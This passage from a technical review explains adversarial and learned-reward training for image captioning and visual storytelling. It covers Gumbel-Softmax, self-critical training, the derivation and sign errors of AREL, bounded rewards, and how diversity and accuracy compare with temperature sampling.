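where Kᵢ and Kⱼ are the projected vectors and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The result is 1 for identical captions and close to 0 for very different ones. The network adds up these values for each caption, including the comparison with itself, so the sum is 5 if all the captions are the same and about 1 if they have little in common. It does this with many projections, to capture different kinds of similarity. A parallel calculation compares each caption with the photo, and a final layer combines all the results into one probability.

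The discriminator's loss has the same three parts as that of Dai and colleagues, weighted equally and applied to sets of captions rather than single ones. Shetty and colleagues found it important to include human captions of other photos, because otherwise the discriminator could rely on how varied a set was and ignore the photo. The generator also received the output of an object detector for 80 categories, which the discriminator did not see.

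The other main change is in how the generator learns from the discriminator. Instead of policy gradients, which can be noisy, Shetty and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax, an approximation that lets gradients pass through the choice of a word. It builds on a sampling method that adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the largest sum. This selects each word with exactly its own probability. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, the sums change smoothly as the network's weights change, and only the final choice of the largest sum is abrupt.

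Gumbel-Softmax replaces that step with a smooth one, which gives each word i the weight

exp((gᵢ + log θᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((gⱼ + log θⱼ)/τ).

Here θᵢ is the word's probability, gᵢ is the random number, and τ is a temperature that controls how close the weights come to selecting a single word. Suppose the generator gives "porch" a probability of 0.2 and "steps" 0.8, and the random numbers are 1.9 and 0.1. The sums log θᵢ + gᵢ are 0.29 for "porch" and −0.12 for "steps", so "porch" is selected. At a temperature of 0.5, which Shetty and colleagues used, the smooth weights are 0.70 and 0.30. At 0.1 they would be 0.98 and 0.02.

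In the straight-through version, the discriminator receives the word "porch" with a weight of 1. When computing gradients, the program instead treats the weights as 0.70 and 0.30. This gives the generator more detail than a single reward, because the gradient indicates how the discriminator's output would respond to a shift from "porch" towards "steps". However, the gradient is only approximate, since it is based on a blend of words that the discriminator never received.

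A simpler method, giving the discriminator the generator's word probabilities directly, failed. The discriminator could identify the generator's output just because it consisted of probabilities rather than the definite words of a human caption, so the generator learned nothing useful about language.

Shetty and colleagues gave the generator a second goal, feature matching. Besides raising the discriminator's estimate, the generator has to produce caption sets whose measurements inside the discriminator, averaged over a batch, are close to those of human sets. If human sets have an average similarity of 1.5 on one projection and generated sets have 3, the gap adds to the generator's loss. Without this term, training was unstable unless they mixed in further imitation training.

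Training required several other precautions. The generator needed imitation training first, because without it the generator got stuck producing random strings of words. The discriminator was first trained to tell matching photos and captions from mismatched ones. It then took five training steps for every step of the generator, and more if its accuracy fell below 75%. This last rule makes sense only if generated captions remain distinguishable from human ones, since no discriminator could reliably detect perfect imitations.

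The generator in this design also received random noise but learned to ignore it. Sampling the words one at a time already supplied enough variety. Dai and colleagues relied on the noise to vary their captions, but they chose each final caption by searching for the best one instead of sampling.

### Self-critical training with a learned reward

Dognin and colleagues set out to reduce the computation this kind of training needs. Their method already appears in an early version of their paper, *Improved Image Captioning with Adversarial Semantic Alignment* (Melnyk, Sercu and colleagues, 2018). It uses self-critical training, as Rennie and colleagues had done with CIDEr as the reward, but takes the reward from the discriminator.

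Dognin and colleagues' discriminator uses co-attention to compare the photo and the caption in more detail. In the design of Dai and colleagues, the photo's vector is the same whichever caption comes with it, and the photo and caption vectors are combined only in the final dot product. Dognin and colleagues divide the photo into a 14 by 14 grid and compute how strongly each of the 196 locations relates to each word. The discriminator uses these scores to weight the locations by their relevance to the caption and the words by their relevance to the photo. It then takes the dot product of the two weighted summaries and applies the logistic function. If a caption mentions a hat, the discriminator can therefore give more weight to the part of the photo where a hat should be. The discriminator's loss has the usual three parts, with α and β both set to ½, as in the example above.

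For each photo, the discriminator scores one sampled caption and the greedy caption. With D for the discriminator's score, the generator's weights move in the direction

log [D(I, sample) / D(I, greedy)] · ∇ log p(sample | I).

If the greedy caption is the generic one about the baseball player, which scores 0.12, and the sample is the umpire caption, which scores 0.80, the multiplier is log(0.80/0.12), or about 1.9. Training then makes every word of the sample more likely. If the scores were swapped, the multiplier would be −1.9. Once all captions have the same score, the multiplier is log(1), or zero, and learning stops.

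The logarithm makes the signal depend on the ratio of the two scores. A sampled caption scoring 0.06 against a greedy caption scoring 0.03 gives the same signal as 0.6 against 0.3. This helps early in training, when the discriminator may score nearly every generated caption close to zero and the plain difference between scores would be tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues had likewise recommended that generators maximise log D rather than minimise log(1 − D), which gives weak gradients while D is close to zero.

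Each update needs only two captions per photo and two scores, instead of roughly 150 completions for a ten-word caption. However, every word in the sampled caption gets the same reward, which Dai and colleagues had tried to avoid. Dognin and colleagues found that training still succeeded, which they attribute to the greedy baseline reducing the noise.

Discriminators still supply whole-text rewards of this kind in work on language models. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a small model this way and also shows responses from earlier versions of that model to the discriminator. Recent captioning work has tried other rewards. *CapRL++* (2026) bases its reward on how well a language model answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone.

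Dognin and colleagues also tested a reward that added five times the CIDEr score to log D, which brings back a preference for common wording. For the two baseball captions, the discriminator contributes about +1.9 in favour of the umpire caption, while the CIDEr term contributes 5 × (0.82 − 2.21) = −6.95 if CIDEr enters the reward on this scale. The total is then about −5, so training makes the umpire caption less likely. The measured results were consistent with this. The combined reward raised CIDEr from 97.5 to 111.1, and the generator used less of its vocabulary than with the discriminator alone.

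### Policy gradients against Gumbel-Softmax

With Gumbel-Softmax, the generator receives information about how the score responds to each word, which seems likely to help, since self-critical training provides only one number per caption. Dognin and colleagues compared the two methods on MSCOCO with the same co-attention discriminator. They tried the straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax, with and without feature matching, and a soft version in which the discriminator receives the blended words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the CIDEr score over four training runs with different random starting points.

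| Training method | Mean CIDEr | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critical, log D | 97.5 | 0.8 |
| Self-critical, log D + 5 × CIDEr | 111.1 | 0.7 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, soft | 93.6 | 3.3 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, straight-through | 95.4 | 1.5 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, straight-through with feature matching | 92.1 | 5.4 |

The Gumbel methods often became unstable after 15 epochs, and their results varied more from run to run. Dognin and colleagues also found that the gradients during training were smaller on average and varied less between batches with self-critical training.

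Four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and self-critical training was not always steady. With the simpler discriminator of Dai and colleagues and the added CIDEr term, its standard deviation was 4.9, almost as large as the largest in the Gumbel results.

Dognin and colleagues considered training with the Gumbel methods healthy because the discriminator gave human captions about 0.75, generated captions about 0.5 and unrelated captions about 0.1. If the generator had matched human text, an ideal discriminator would have given both human and generated captions about 0.67. The gap between 0.75 and 0.5 means that the discriminator could still tell human and generated captions apart to some extent.

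Feature matching stabilised training for Shetty and colleagues but coincided with the widest spread in the study by Dognin and colleagues. The two studies used different versions, however. Shetty and colleagues matched averages over a batch of caption sets, which leaves each caption free to vary. Dognin and colleagues pulled the vectors for each generated caption towards those for one human caption of the same photo, which is closer to rewarding similarity to a reference. Their discriminator also judged captions one at a time, so their comparison does not show how self-critical training would perform against Gumbel-Softmax if the discriminator judged five captions together.

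## How adversarial reward learning works for visual stories

In the theory behind AREL, the storytelling method of Wang and colleagues, the learned reward measures how likely people are to write a story. Some signs in the printed equations are reversed, but the derivation holds. However, the theory fits poorly with the bounded rewards that the researchers needed for stable training. With such rewards, the best generator in theory would write almost nothing but random words. AREL's stories were fluent probably because the generator had first learned by imitation and changed little afterward.

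### What earlier discriminators judged

Two groups had already trained storytelling systems against discriminators. In *Multimodal Storytelling via Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) treated a story as a chain of names and terms that sums up a news event. Their system's chain for the disappearance of flight MH370 went from the pilot's name to the flight, then to "India" and "debris". They trained the system on 1,310 chains about homicides and 934 about protests, and tested it on events outside the training data.

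In one study, the discriminator evaluated chains of vectors instead of sentences. The vectors represented words, related images, or the difference between the two. The researchers collected 1,000 ratings from online workers, who picked the chain that best matched the pattern of an example. The workers chose the full system's chains 31% of the time and a text-only version's 28%, compared with 23% and 17% for two systems without a discriminator.

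Chen, Zhang and colleagues also left the logarithms out of the discriminator's loss, following a GAN variant called Wasserstein GAN. The discriminator then maximises the gap between its average scores for human and generated chains. AREL's reward network has the same objective.

*Show, Reward and Tell* (2018) came closer to AREL because it generated sentences for photo sequences. In it, Wang, Fu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AREL, used two discriminators. One classified each photo-sentence pair as matching, mismatched or generated. The other judged the style of the whole story, classifying it as a real story, a random combination of real sentences, or a generated story. It learned from the random combinations which sentences belong together, but it represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, so it could not detect scrambled words within a sentence.

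The reward for a sentence was a weighted sum of the probability that the sentence matches its photo and the probability that the story is real. A weight of about 0.7 on the first gave the best results. On VIST, the METEOR score was 11.03 without discriminators, 12.19 with only the photo discriminator, 11.15 with only the style discriminator and 12.32 with both. Most of the gain therefore came from checking sentences against photos. (All four scores are far below those in the AREL experiments, which used different scoring code.) Thirty volunteers also preferred Wang, Fu and colleagues' system to three others, but they did not rate a version without discriminators, so their ratings do not show what the discriminators contributed.

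### Five sentences, five rewards

AREL's generator has the usual encoder and decoder. The encoder reads the five photos in both directions, so its summary of each photo includes information about the photos before and after it. The decoder then turns each summary into a sentence, running on all five in parallel with the same weights. Wang and colleagues describe this as five decoders.

Each decoder generates its sentence without access to the other four. In a human story that Wang and colleagues print, the first sentence introduces a brother who has graduated, and the last says that "he" met the mascot. AREL's last decoder would not receive the mention of a brother, and only the photos could indicate that a man was probably involved.

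The reward network also handles each sentence separately. It represents the words as vectors and slides filters over them, each covering two, three or four words at a time. In "my mom and dad attended", a three-word filter covers "my mom and", "mom and dad" and "and dad attended". Each filter learns to respond to certain kinds of phrases. The network condenses these responses into one vector, adds a vector computed from the photo, and turns the result into a number, the reward R.

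Wang and colleagues found that a separate reward for each sentence guided the generator better than one reward for the whole story. If four sentences are good and one is bad, only the bad one gets a low reward. But the rewards don't depend on how the sentences fit together. A sentence that suits two similar photos can earn a high reward both times, and AREL's stories sometimes repeat sentences. The style discriminator in *Show, Reward and Tell* could in principle penalise this repetition.

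AREL also lacks the mismatched examples that the captioning discriminators and *Show, Reward and Tell* relied on. Its reward network compares only human and generated stories, both paired with the right photos, so training does less to teach it to check the text against the photos.

### From rewards to probabilities

Let W be a story, h(W) the probability that a person writes it for the given photos, and π(W) the probability that the generator does. AREL turns the reward into a third distribution, called a Boltzmann distribution:

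p(W) = exp(R(W)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(W)).

The sum covers every possible story and makes the probabilities add up to one. One extra unit of reward multiplies a story's probability by e, or about 2.7. If the rewards were ideal, p would equal h.

Nobody can compute Z, because there are far too many possible stories. AREL avoids the problem by comparing p with two other distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

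KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a(W) log [a(W) / b(W)],

is zero if a and b are the same and positive otherwise. AREL's objective is

J = KL(h ‖ p) − KL(π ‖ p).

The reward network is trained to minimize J by moving p towards the human stories and away from the generated ones. The generator is trained to maximize J, which it can do only by moving π towards p.

To expand the objective, substitute log p(W) = R(W) − log Z. With E for an average and H(a) = −Σ a(W) log a(W) for the entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability, the two parts are

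KL(h ‖ p) = −H(h) − E_h[R] + log Z,

KL(π ‖ p) = −H(π) − E_π[R] + log Z.

Both contain log Z, so it cancels in the subtraction:

J = E_π[R] − E_h[R] + H(π) − H(h).

The entropies do not depend on the reward network, so training it means widening the gap between the average reward for human stories and the average for generated ones. Both averages can be estimated from samples.

Suppose only two stories, A and B, are possible, and people write A 80% of the time. The reward is currently 1 for A and 0 for B, so p gives A a probability of 73%, and KL(h ‖ p) is 0.013. If the generator writes each story half the time, J is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.69 − 0.50, or about −0.11. If the generator matches p and writes A 73% of the time, J rises to 0.013, the same as KL(h ‖ p).

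This holds in general. KL(π ‖ p) is never negative, so J can't exceed KL(h ‖ p), and the two are equal exactly when π equals p. If the generator always matched p, the reward network would minimise KL(h ‖ p). This maximises the probability of human stories under p, which is maximum likelihood training applied to the rewards. In the example, training would continue until the rewards of A and B differed by log 4, or 1.39.

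### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward. Many rewards can explain the same examples, including one that is equal for all behaviour. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy version, which narrows the choice. It assumes that people choose an action sequence with a probability proportional to exp(reward), and fits the reward by maximum likelihood.

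AREL makes the same assumption, with stories as the action sequences. The exact gradient for the reward network's weights θ would be

E_h[∇R] − E_p[∇R],

which raises the rewards of human stories and lowers those of stories drawn from p. The second term comes from log Z. Drawing stories from p is hard, so AREL uses the generator's stories instead. The gradient is then exact only if the generator matches p. If it does not, a bad story can keep a high reward for as long as the generator never writes it.

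The order of the two steps also matters. The bound assumes that the generator adapts fully to each new reward, but Wang and colleagues write the objective in the opposite order, with the reward network adapting fully to each generator. If the reward could take any value within fixed limits, both orders would give the same result, because J is linear in the reward and concave in π. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. In practice, neither network adapts fully, because training switches between them every 50 or 100 iterations.

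### The generator's update and the reversed signs

To increase J, the generator needs a high average reward and a high entropy. Its gradient is

E_π[(R(W) − log π(W) − b) ∇ log π(W)],

where b is again a baseline. This is the policy gradient from self-critical training, except for the baseline and the term −log π(W), which comes from the entropy. That term is a bonus for stories that the generator considers unlikely, and it discourages the generator from writing the same few stories every time.

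Neither the published conference version of the paper nor the expanded version gives a set of updates that matches this derivation. The table shows which direction each version moves the two networks. "Gap gradient" means E_h[∇R] − E_π[∇R].

| Version | Reward network | Weight on each sampled story for the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation above | + gap gradient | R − log π − b |
| Published version | − gap gradient | −(R + log π − b) |
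| Expanded version | − gap gradient | −(R − log π − b) |

Taken literally, both printed versions train the reward network to give human stories low rewards, and then train the generator to produce stories that get low rewards. For the reward, these two reversals cancel out. The published version is consistent if R is a penalty instead of a reward. Replacing R with −R in the first row gives the second row, except for the sign of the baseline, which makes no difference.

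A likely cause is that the published version mixes two conventions. Researchers often write a Boltzmann distribution as exp(−E)/Z, where E is an energy and low values are good. Wang and colleagues show this formula in their conference slides when they introduce their own version with exp(R). The published updates fit the energy convention, while the definition of p fits the reward convention.

The expanded version corrects the sign of log π but still subtracts the whole gradient. Implemented as written, this update would penalise entropy and push the generator towards repeating a few stories. Its pseudocode also collects human stories in the generator's step, although only the reward network needs them.

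These are probably errors in the notation, not in the experiments. In the expanded version, Wang and colleagues' plot of the learned rewards shows that human stories score higher on average than generated ones, as they should if R is a reward. *BERT-hLSTMs* (Su, Dai and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on visual storytelling, also describes AREL as moving the Boltzmann distribution towards the training stories and away from the generated ones.

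### What a bounded reward can express

Wang and colleagues found that training became very unstable when the reward had no upper limit. This is probably because the network can widen the gap between the rewards for human and generated stories just by scaling up all rewards. If human stories score 1 point more on average, multiplying all rewards by ten widens the gap to 10 points without making the network any better at telling the two apart. In exact maximum likelihood training, log Z would also grow and counteract this, but in AREL only the generator's response can, and it may be too slow.

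They therefore passed the reward through one of two functions, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Both keep the reward between −1 and 1. This solved the practical problem but undermines the theory, because the ratio between the probabilities of any two texts under p is now at most

exp(1) / exp(−1) = e² ≈ 7.4.

In the example with two stories, this is enough if people write A 80% of the time, since the rewards need to differ by only 1.39. If people wrote A 99% of the time, the rewards would have to differ by log 99, or 4.6, but they can't differ by more than 2. (The published version names the sigmoid function instead of SoftSign. A sigmoid keeps the reward between 0 and 1, which would lower the largest ratio to 2.7.)

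The limit matters much more for real text. AREL's vocabulary of 9,837 words allows about 8 × 10³⁹ different ten-word strings. In the captioning experiment of Guo and colleagues, a rule based on common word sequences left an average of 56 options per word. At that rate, very roughly 56¹⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁷, of the strings would be fluent, which is about one in 3 × 10²².

Suppose the reward network is perfect and gives every fluent sentence a reward of 1 and every other string −1. Each fluent sentence is then 7.4 times as likely as each random string, but random strings are so much more numerous that a generator matching p would write a fluent sentence only about once in 4 × 10²¹ attempts. For half of its output to be fluent, the rewards of fluent and random strings would have to differ by about 52 rather than 2. The estimate of the number of fluent sentences is crude, but even if it were too low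 by a factor of a billion, fluent text would still be extremely rare.

Summing the rewards of a story's five sentences does not help the distribution favor fluent text. The sum can range from −5 to 5, which raises the largest possible ratio between two stories' probabilities to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But only about one in 10¹¹² possible stories is fluent, compared with about one in 10²² possible sentences. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the distribution treats each sentence separately, and the largest ratio for each is still 7.4. If the story's reward were the average of the five instead, the largest ratio for the whole story would be 7.4.

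Multiplying the reward by a constant would relax the limit. A factor of 26 would be enough for the ten-word sentences above. Neither version of the paper includes such a factor in its equations.

### Why the stories were fluent anyway

AREL did not produce random words, so the generator cannot have come close to the theoretical optimum. Wang and colleagues first trained it by imitation for roughly five to ten hours, using scheduled sampling, in which the generator sometimes continues from its own words instead of the human ones. They then started AREL from the best of these models, which gave the generator a good starting position. The instructions for their released code follow the same order.

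Such a warm start is common. Wang, Fu and colleagues call it important for their storytelling model, and *Curiosity-driven Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Visual Paragraph Generation* (2019) says that reinforcement learning for long text usually needs a long period of supervised training first because it learns little from each sample.

Policy gradients also change a generator gradually. They adjust the probabilities of texts that the generator samples, and after imitation training it hardly ever samples random strings, so the huge number of such strings has little influence at first. To produce the final stories, Wang and colleagues used beam search, keeping three partial sentences at a time. This can hide some of the damage if the generator has started to give more probability to odd words.

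Still, the entropy term would eventually harm training if kept at full strength. Suppose the generator samples two ten-word sentences, a good one whose words each have a probability of 0.30 and a bad one whose words each have a probability of 0.20. The good sentence gets the highest reward, 1, and the bad one the lowest, −1. Adding −log π brings the totals to about 13.0 for the good sentence and 15.1 for the bad one. Training would then favour the bad sentence, because the difference in entropy bonus exceeds the largest possible difference in reward.

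Without the entropy term, the limit of 7.4 no longer applies, and the generator maximises only the average reward. With enough training, even a tiny advantage in reward can then make one sentence far more likely than another, which risks too little variety. Wang and colleagues leave the term out when they compare AREL's loss with those of GANs, but they include it in their gradient formula.

However, a warm start alone does not guarantee fluency. The generators that Wang and colleagues trained on METEOR and ROUGE-L also learned by imitation first, but still ended up writing nonsense. AREL is further protected because its reward network keeps learning from the generator's latest stories. If the generator began to write "to be a of the", the network could quickly learn that human stories do not contain such phrases, which are short enough for its filters to detect.

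Later methods protect fluency more directly. The method described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for software that trains language models with reinforcement learning, keeps the model close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. If AREL's objective replaced the entropy term with a penalty KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the imitation-trained generator, the best policy would be

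π(W) ∝ π₀(W) · exp(R(W)).

A factor of 7.4 would then be harmless, and perhaps useful, because the imitation-trained generator would supply the fluency and the reward would only have to choose among fluent stories. Reward models trained on human preferences also have no fixed range in the standard formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where only the differences between scores affect the predicted preferences.

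### AREL's loss compared with GAN losses

Wang and colleagues argue that AREL also avoids two known problems with GAN training because its generator minimises the average of −R, without a logarithm. A GAN generator usually minimises the average of either −log D or log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the story. Citing the paper that introduced Wasserstein GAN, they say that the first loss tends to give unstable gradients and the second vanishing ones.

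The argument does not apply directly to AREL, because the cited analysis concerns generators that receive gradients through the discriminator. AREL's generator, like that of Dai and colleagues, receives only a reward for each text, so its training depends on how much rewards differ between samples. The tanh version is easy to compare because tanh(x) equals 2D − 1 if D is the logistic function of 2x. The table shows the difference in reward between two stories under each loss.

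| D for the two stories | Loss −log D | Loss log(1 − D) | AREL with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.97 and 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.04 |

AREL's reward never produces the very large differences that a logarithm can, so the claim about instability has some merit. But when the reward network gives both stories very low scores, as in the first row, the difference almost vanishes, just as it does with log(1 − D). This usually happens early in training, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues recommended −log D. Adam, the optimiser Wang and colleagues used, partly compensates by rescaling small gradients, but it would not stop an entropy term from outweighing the reward.

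SoftSign flattens out more slowly than tanh. If the network's raw scores for two stories are −4 and −3, SoftSign turns them into −0.80 and −0.75, while tanh leaves a difference of only 0.004. Neither version was clearly better on the automatic scores, and AREL scored only slightly higher than the GAN that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison. *Show, Reward and Tell* had used a reward without a logarithm before AREL did.

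The reward network's loss differs more from that of a GAN. An ideal GAN discriminator gives graded scores. If people write a sentence for 2% of similar photos and the generator writes it for 3%, the sentence scores 0.40 under the original GAN formula, and if the generator's rate drops to 1.9%, the score rises to 0.51. An ideal AREL reward network only has to maximise the gap between its rewards for human and generated sentences, within its output limits, so it would give the sentence −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Real networks change more smoothly, but the loss still pushes them towards extreme rewards. A generator that trains for 50 or 100 iterations on such a reward can easily make the sentence too common, because the reward stays fixed until the reward network's next turn.

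## Automatic measurements of text trained with learned rewards

Captioners trained against a discriminator scored lower on conventional metrics than those trained by imitation, while storytellers trained against a discriminator scored slightly higher. The adversarial captioners used a larger vocabulary and wrote more sentences that were not in the training data, but an imitation-trained captioner matched them on both when researchers made its word choice more random. The one adversarial captioner tested for object hallucination named fewer absent objects than its baseline. Training on CIDEr often made captioners name more of them.

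### Lower scores for captions, small gains for stories

Dai and colleagues scored captions from their adversarial generator, from a similar generator trained only with cross-entropy, and from people. To score the human captions, they picked one per photo at random and compared it with the others for that photo. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Captions from | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | SPICE |
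|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | People | 19.2 | 24.0 | 46.5 | 84.9 | 21.1 |
| MSCOCO | Cross-entropy | 29.9 | 24.8 | 52.7 | 102.0 | 19.9 |
| MSCOCO | Adversarial | 20.7 | 22.4 | 47.5 | 79.5 | 18.2 |
| Flickr30k | People | 18.5 | 19.4 | 42.3 | 62.7 | 15.9 |
| Flickr30k | Cross-entropy | 30.5 | 21.5 | 47.9 | 76.7 | 16.8 |
| Flickr30k | Adversarial | 8.8 | 13.2 | 33.0 | 20.2 | 8.7 |

On MSCOCO, the adversarial captions scored 22.5 points lower on CIDEr than the cross-entropy captions, but captions written by people scored 17 points lower too. If a generator learned to write exactly like people, its CIDEr score would fall from 102 to about 85. A drop in CIDEr alone therefore can't show whether a generator's captions have become more human or less accurate.

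SPICE scores are clearer evidence because they measure content instead of wording. On MSCOCO, human captions had the highest SPICE score and the adversarial generator's captions had the lowest. More humanlike captions should have scored higher, so the adversarial captions probably did lose some accuracy.

On Flickr30k the fall is too large to attribute to human-like wording, since the adversarial generator's CIDEr score was less than a third of the human captions' score. Dai and colleagues do not explain this, but one possible cause is that they had fewer than 30,000 training photos for Flickr30k, compared with about 82,000 for MSCOCO. Their evaluator still scored the adversarial captions on Flickr30k almost as high as the human ones, with averages of 0.456 and 0.464.

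Other adversarial captioners also lost points, though not always as many. With beam search, Shetty and colleagues' captioner fell from 27.2 to 23.9 on METEOR and from 18.7 to 16.7 on SPICE. Dognin and colleagues' captioner lost only about four CIDEr points and 0.4 METEOR points when the discriminator alone supplied the reward.

For stories, Wang and colleagues compared AREL with cross-entropy training and an ordinary GAN. The AREL rows differ in the function that limits the reward and in the number of iterations between switches.

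| Training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| GAN | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.0 |
| AREL, SoftSign, 50 | 14.0 | 34.9 | 29.4 | 9.1 |
| AREL, tanh, 50 | 14.1 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 9.5 |
| AREL, SoftSign, 100 | 13.2 | 35.1 | 29.3 | 9.6 |
| AREL, tanh, 100 | 14.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 |

AREL gained at most 0.4 points on METEOR and 0.9 on CIDEr, and every version lost slightly on ROUGE-L. The CIDEr scores of the four versions differ by up to 0.5 points, about as much as they differ from the GAN's. These scores therefore give little reason to prefer AREL to a GAN, or even to cross-entropy training. They are also weak evidence against AREL, because nonsensical text had scored 40.2 on METEOR. Wang and colleagues turned to human judges for this reason.

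### More words and more new sentences

Shetty and colleagues measured diversity on 5,000 test photos, with five captions for each. They counted the different words across all the captions and calculated the share of captions that do not occur in the training set. For each photo, they divided the number of different word pairs by the total number of words, and computed mBLEU, the BLEU score of each caption against the other four. A high mBLEU means that the five captions are much alike.

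| Captions from | Vocabulary | New sentences | Distinct word pairs | mBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, beam search | 1,085 | 44.3% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 2,176 | 72.5% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Cross-entropy, sampling | 1,460 | 55.2% | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial, sampling | 2,671 | 79.8% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| People | 7,253 | 95.1% | 0.74 | 0.20 |

With beam search, adversarial training doubled the vocabulary, but it was still only 30% as large as the human vocabulary. The new words were not confined to one frequency range, such as very rare words.

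The researchers also checked whether each generator used common phrases too often. With 83,000 training photos and 5,000 test photos, a phrase that occurs 1,000 times in the training captions should occur about 60 times in the test captions. The cross-entropy generator used common words and phrases more often than expected and rare ones less often. The adversarial generator came close to the human rates for single words but still underused some rare words. It improved less on sequences of two or three words.

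A learned reward does not always produce this diversity. In a smaller experiment with an older image network, the cross-entropy generator used 1,367 words and scored 24.7 on METEOR. Training against a discriminator that judged one caption at a time cut these figures to 812 words and 17.9. With a discriminator that judged five captions together, the vocabulary grew to 1,810 words, and feature matching raised it to 2,547. METEOR recovered only to 20.7. Judging captions one at a time need not reduce diversity, however. The discriminator of Dognin and colleagues also did this, and their generator's vocabulary grew from 9.2% to 11.0% of the available words.

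SPICE can also be split by type of content. With beam search, the adversarial captions of Shetty and colleagues raised the score for counts from 2.5 to 8.0 and for sizes from 3.4 to 5.2. The score for objects fell from 34.5 to 31.8, and for relations from 4.9 to 3.4. The score for colours fell with beam search but rose with sampling.

The gain on counts does not mean that most of the numbers were right. SPICE combines precision with recall, so a generator that rarely mentions numbers scores close to zero even if the few it gives are correct, and one that mentions them more often can score higher despite making more mistakes. Dai and colleagues found wrong counts and colours among their own generator's typical errors.

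### Raising the sampling temperature instead

Adversarial training is not the only way to make captions more diverse. When a program samples a caption, it can change the generator's probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. If s(w) is the generator's raw score for a word, the probability of choosing it is

p(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σᵥ exp(s(v)/T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely words, and a higher one makes the choice more even. Suppose the generator gives "porch" a probability of 20% and "steps" 80%. At a temperature of 0.8, the probability of "porch" is 15%, and at one third it is only 1.5%.

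Shetty and colleagues sampled from both their generators at a temperature of one third, so their cross-entropy captions were bound to be repetitive. In *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020) trained a similar cross-entropy captioner and sampled from it at several temperatures. Like Shetty and colleagues, they computed METEOR and SPICE on the most probable of five sampled captions and the diversity statistics on all five.

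| Captions from | METEOR | SPICE | Distinct word pairs | mBLEU | Vocabulary | New sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shetty and colleagues, cross-entropy | 26.5 | 18.6 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1,460 | 55.2% |
| Shetty and colleagues, adversarial | 23.6 | 16.6 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 2,671 | 79.8% |
| New cross-entropy model, T = 0.33 | 26.6 | 18.7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1,219 | 58.3% |
| T = 0.5 | 26.0 | 18.3 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1,683 | 75.6% |
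| T = 0.7 | 25.0 | 17.4 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 2,573 | 89.9% |
| T = 0.8 | 24.0 | 16.6 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 3,206 | 94.4% |
| T = 0.9 | 22.8 | 15.7 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 3,969 | 97.1% |
| T = 1 | 21.4 | 14.4 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 4,875 | 98.7% |
| People | – | – | 0.74 | 0.20 | 7,253 | 95.1% |

At a temperature of 0.8, the cross-entropy captions were more diverse than the adversarial ones on every measure. They also scored slightly higher on METEOR and the same on SPICE. At 0.7, they scored higher on both accuracy measures and on every diversity measure except vocabulary, which was 98 words smaller.

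Better image features do not explain this, because Luo and Shakhnarovich used a shallower image network than Shetty and colleagues, whose generator also received an object detector's output. At a temperature of 0.33, the new model performed much like the old cross-entropy model, so the two are comparable.

The result shows that a captioner does not need a discriminator to reach this level of diversity. It also casts doubt on the diversity statistics as evidence of human-like writing. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.8 brought the share of new sentences and the mBLEU score almost exactly to the human level, though the vocabulary was less than half the size of the human one. At a temperature of 1, the captions were more varied than human ones on most measures but had the lowest accuracy scores in the table.

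These results do not show that the adversarial captions were worse in every respect. The table covers only one temperature for the adversarial generator, which might have done better at another. The accuracy scores also depend on similarity to the references, and Luo and Shakhnarovich did not ask people to judge the captions. They also did not test the designs of Dai and colleagues or Dognin and colleagues.

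Many applications also need only one caption per photo. With beam search producing that caption, the adversarial generator used 1,508 distinct words and the cross-entropy generator used 756. The temperature table does not show the cross-entropy model's vocabulary size when it must produce a single, reliable caption.

Experiments on text without images partly make up for having adversarial results at only one temperature. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) varied the temperature of both GANs and generators trained by maximum likelihood. The maximum-likelihood generators offered a better combination of quality and diversity across the whole range. Lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the GAN's poorer results, because the researchers tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only a sixth as many of the likelihood model.

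One of their tests shows how an untuned temperature can make a GAN look better than it is. The training text comes from a known network, so researchers can compute how improbable each generated sentence is under that network, with lower values being better. The likelihood model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 and 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, while the GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. The test does not measure diversity, so a model that repeated one very probable sentence would do well on it.

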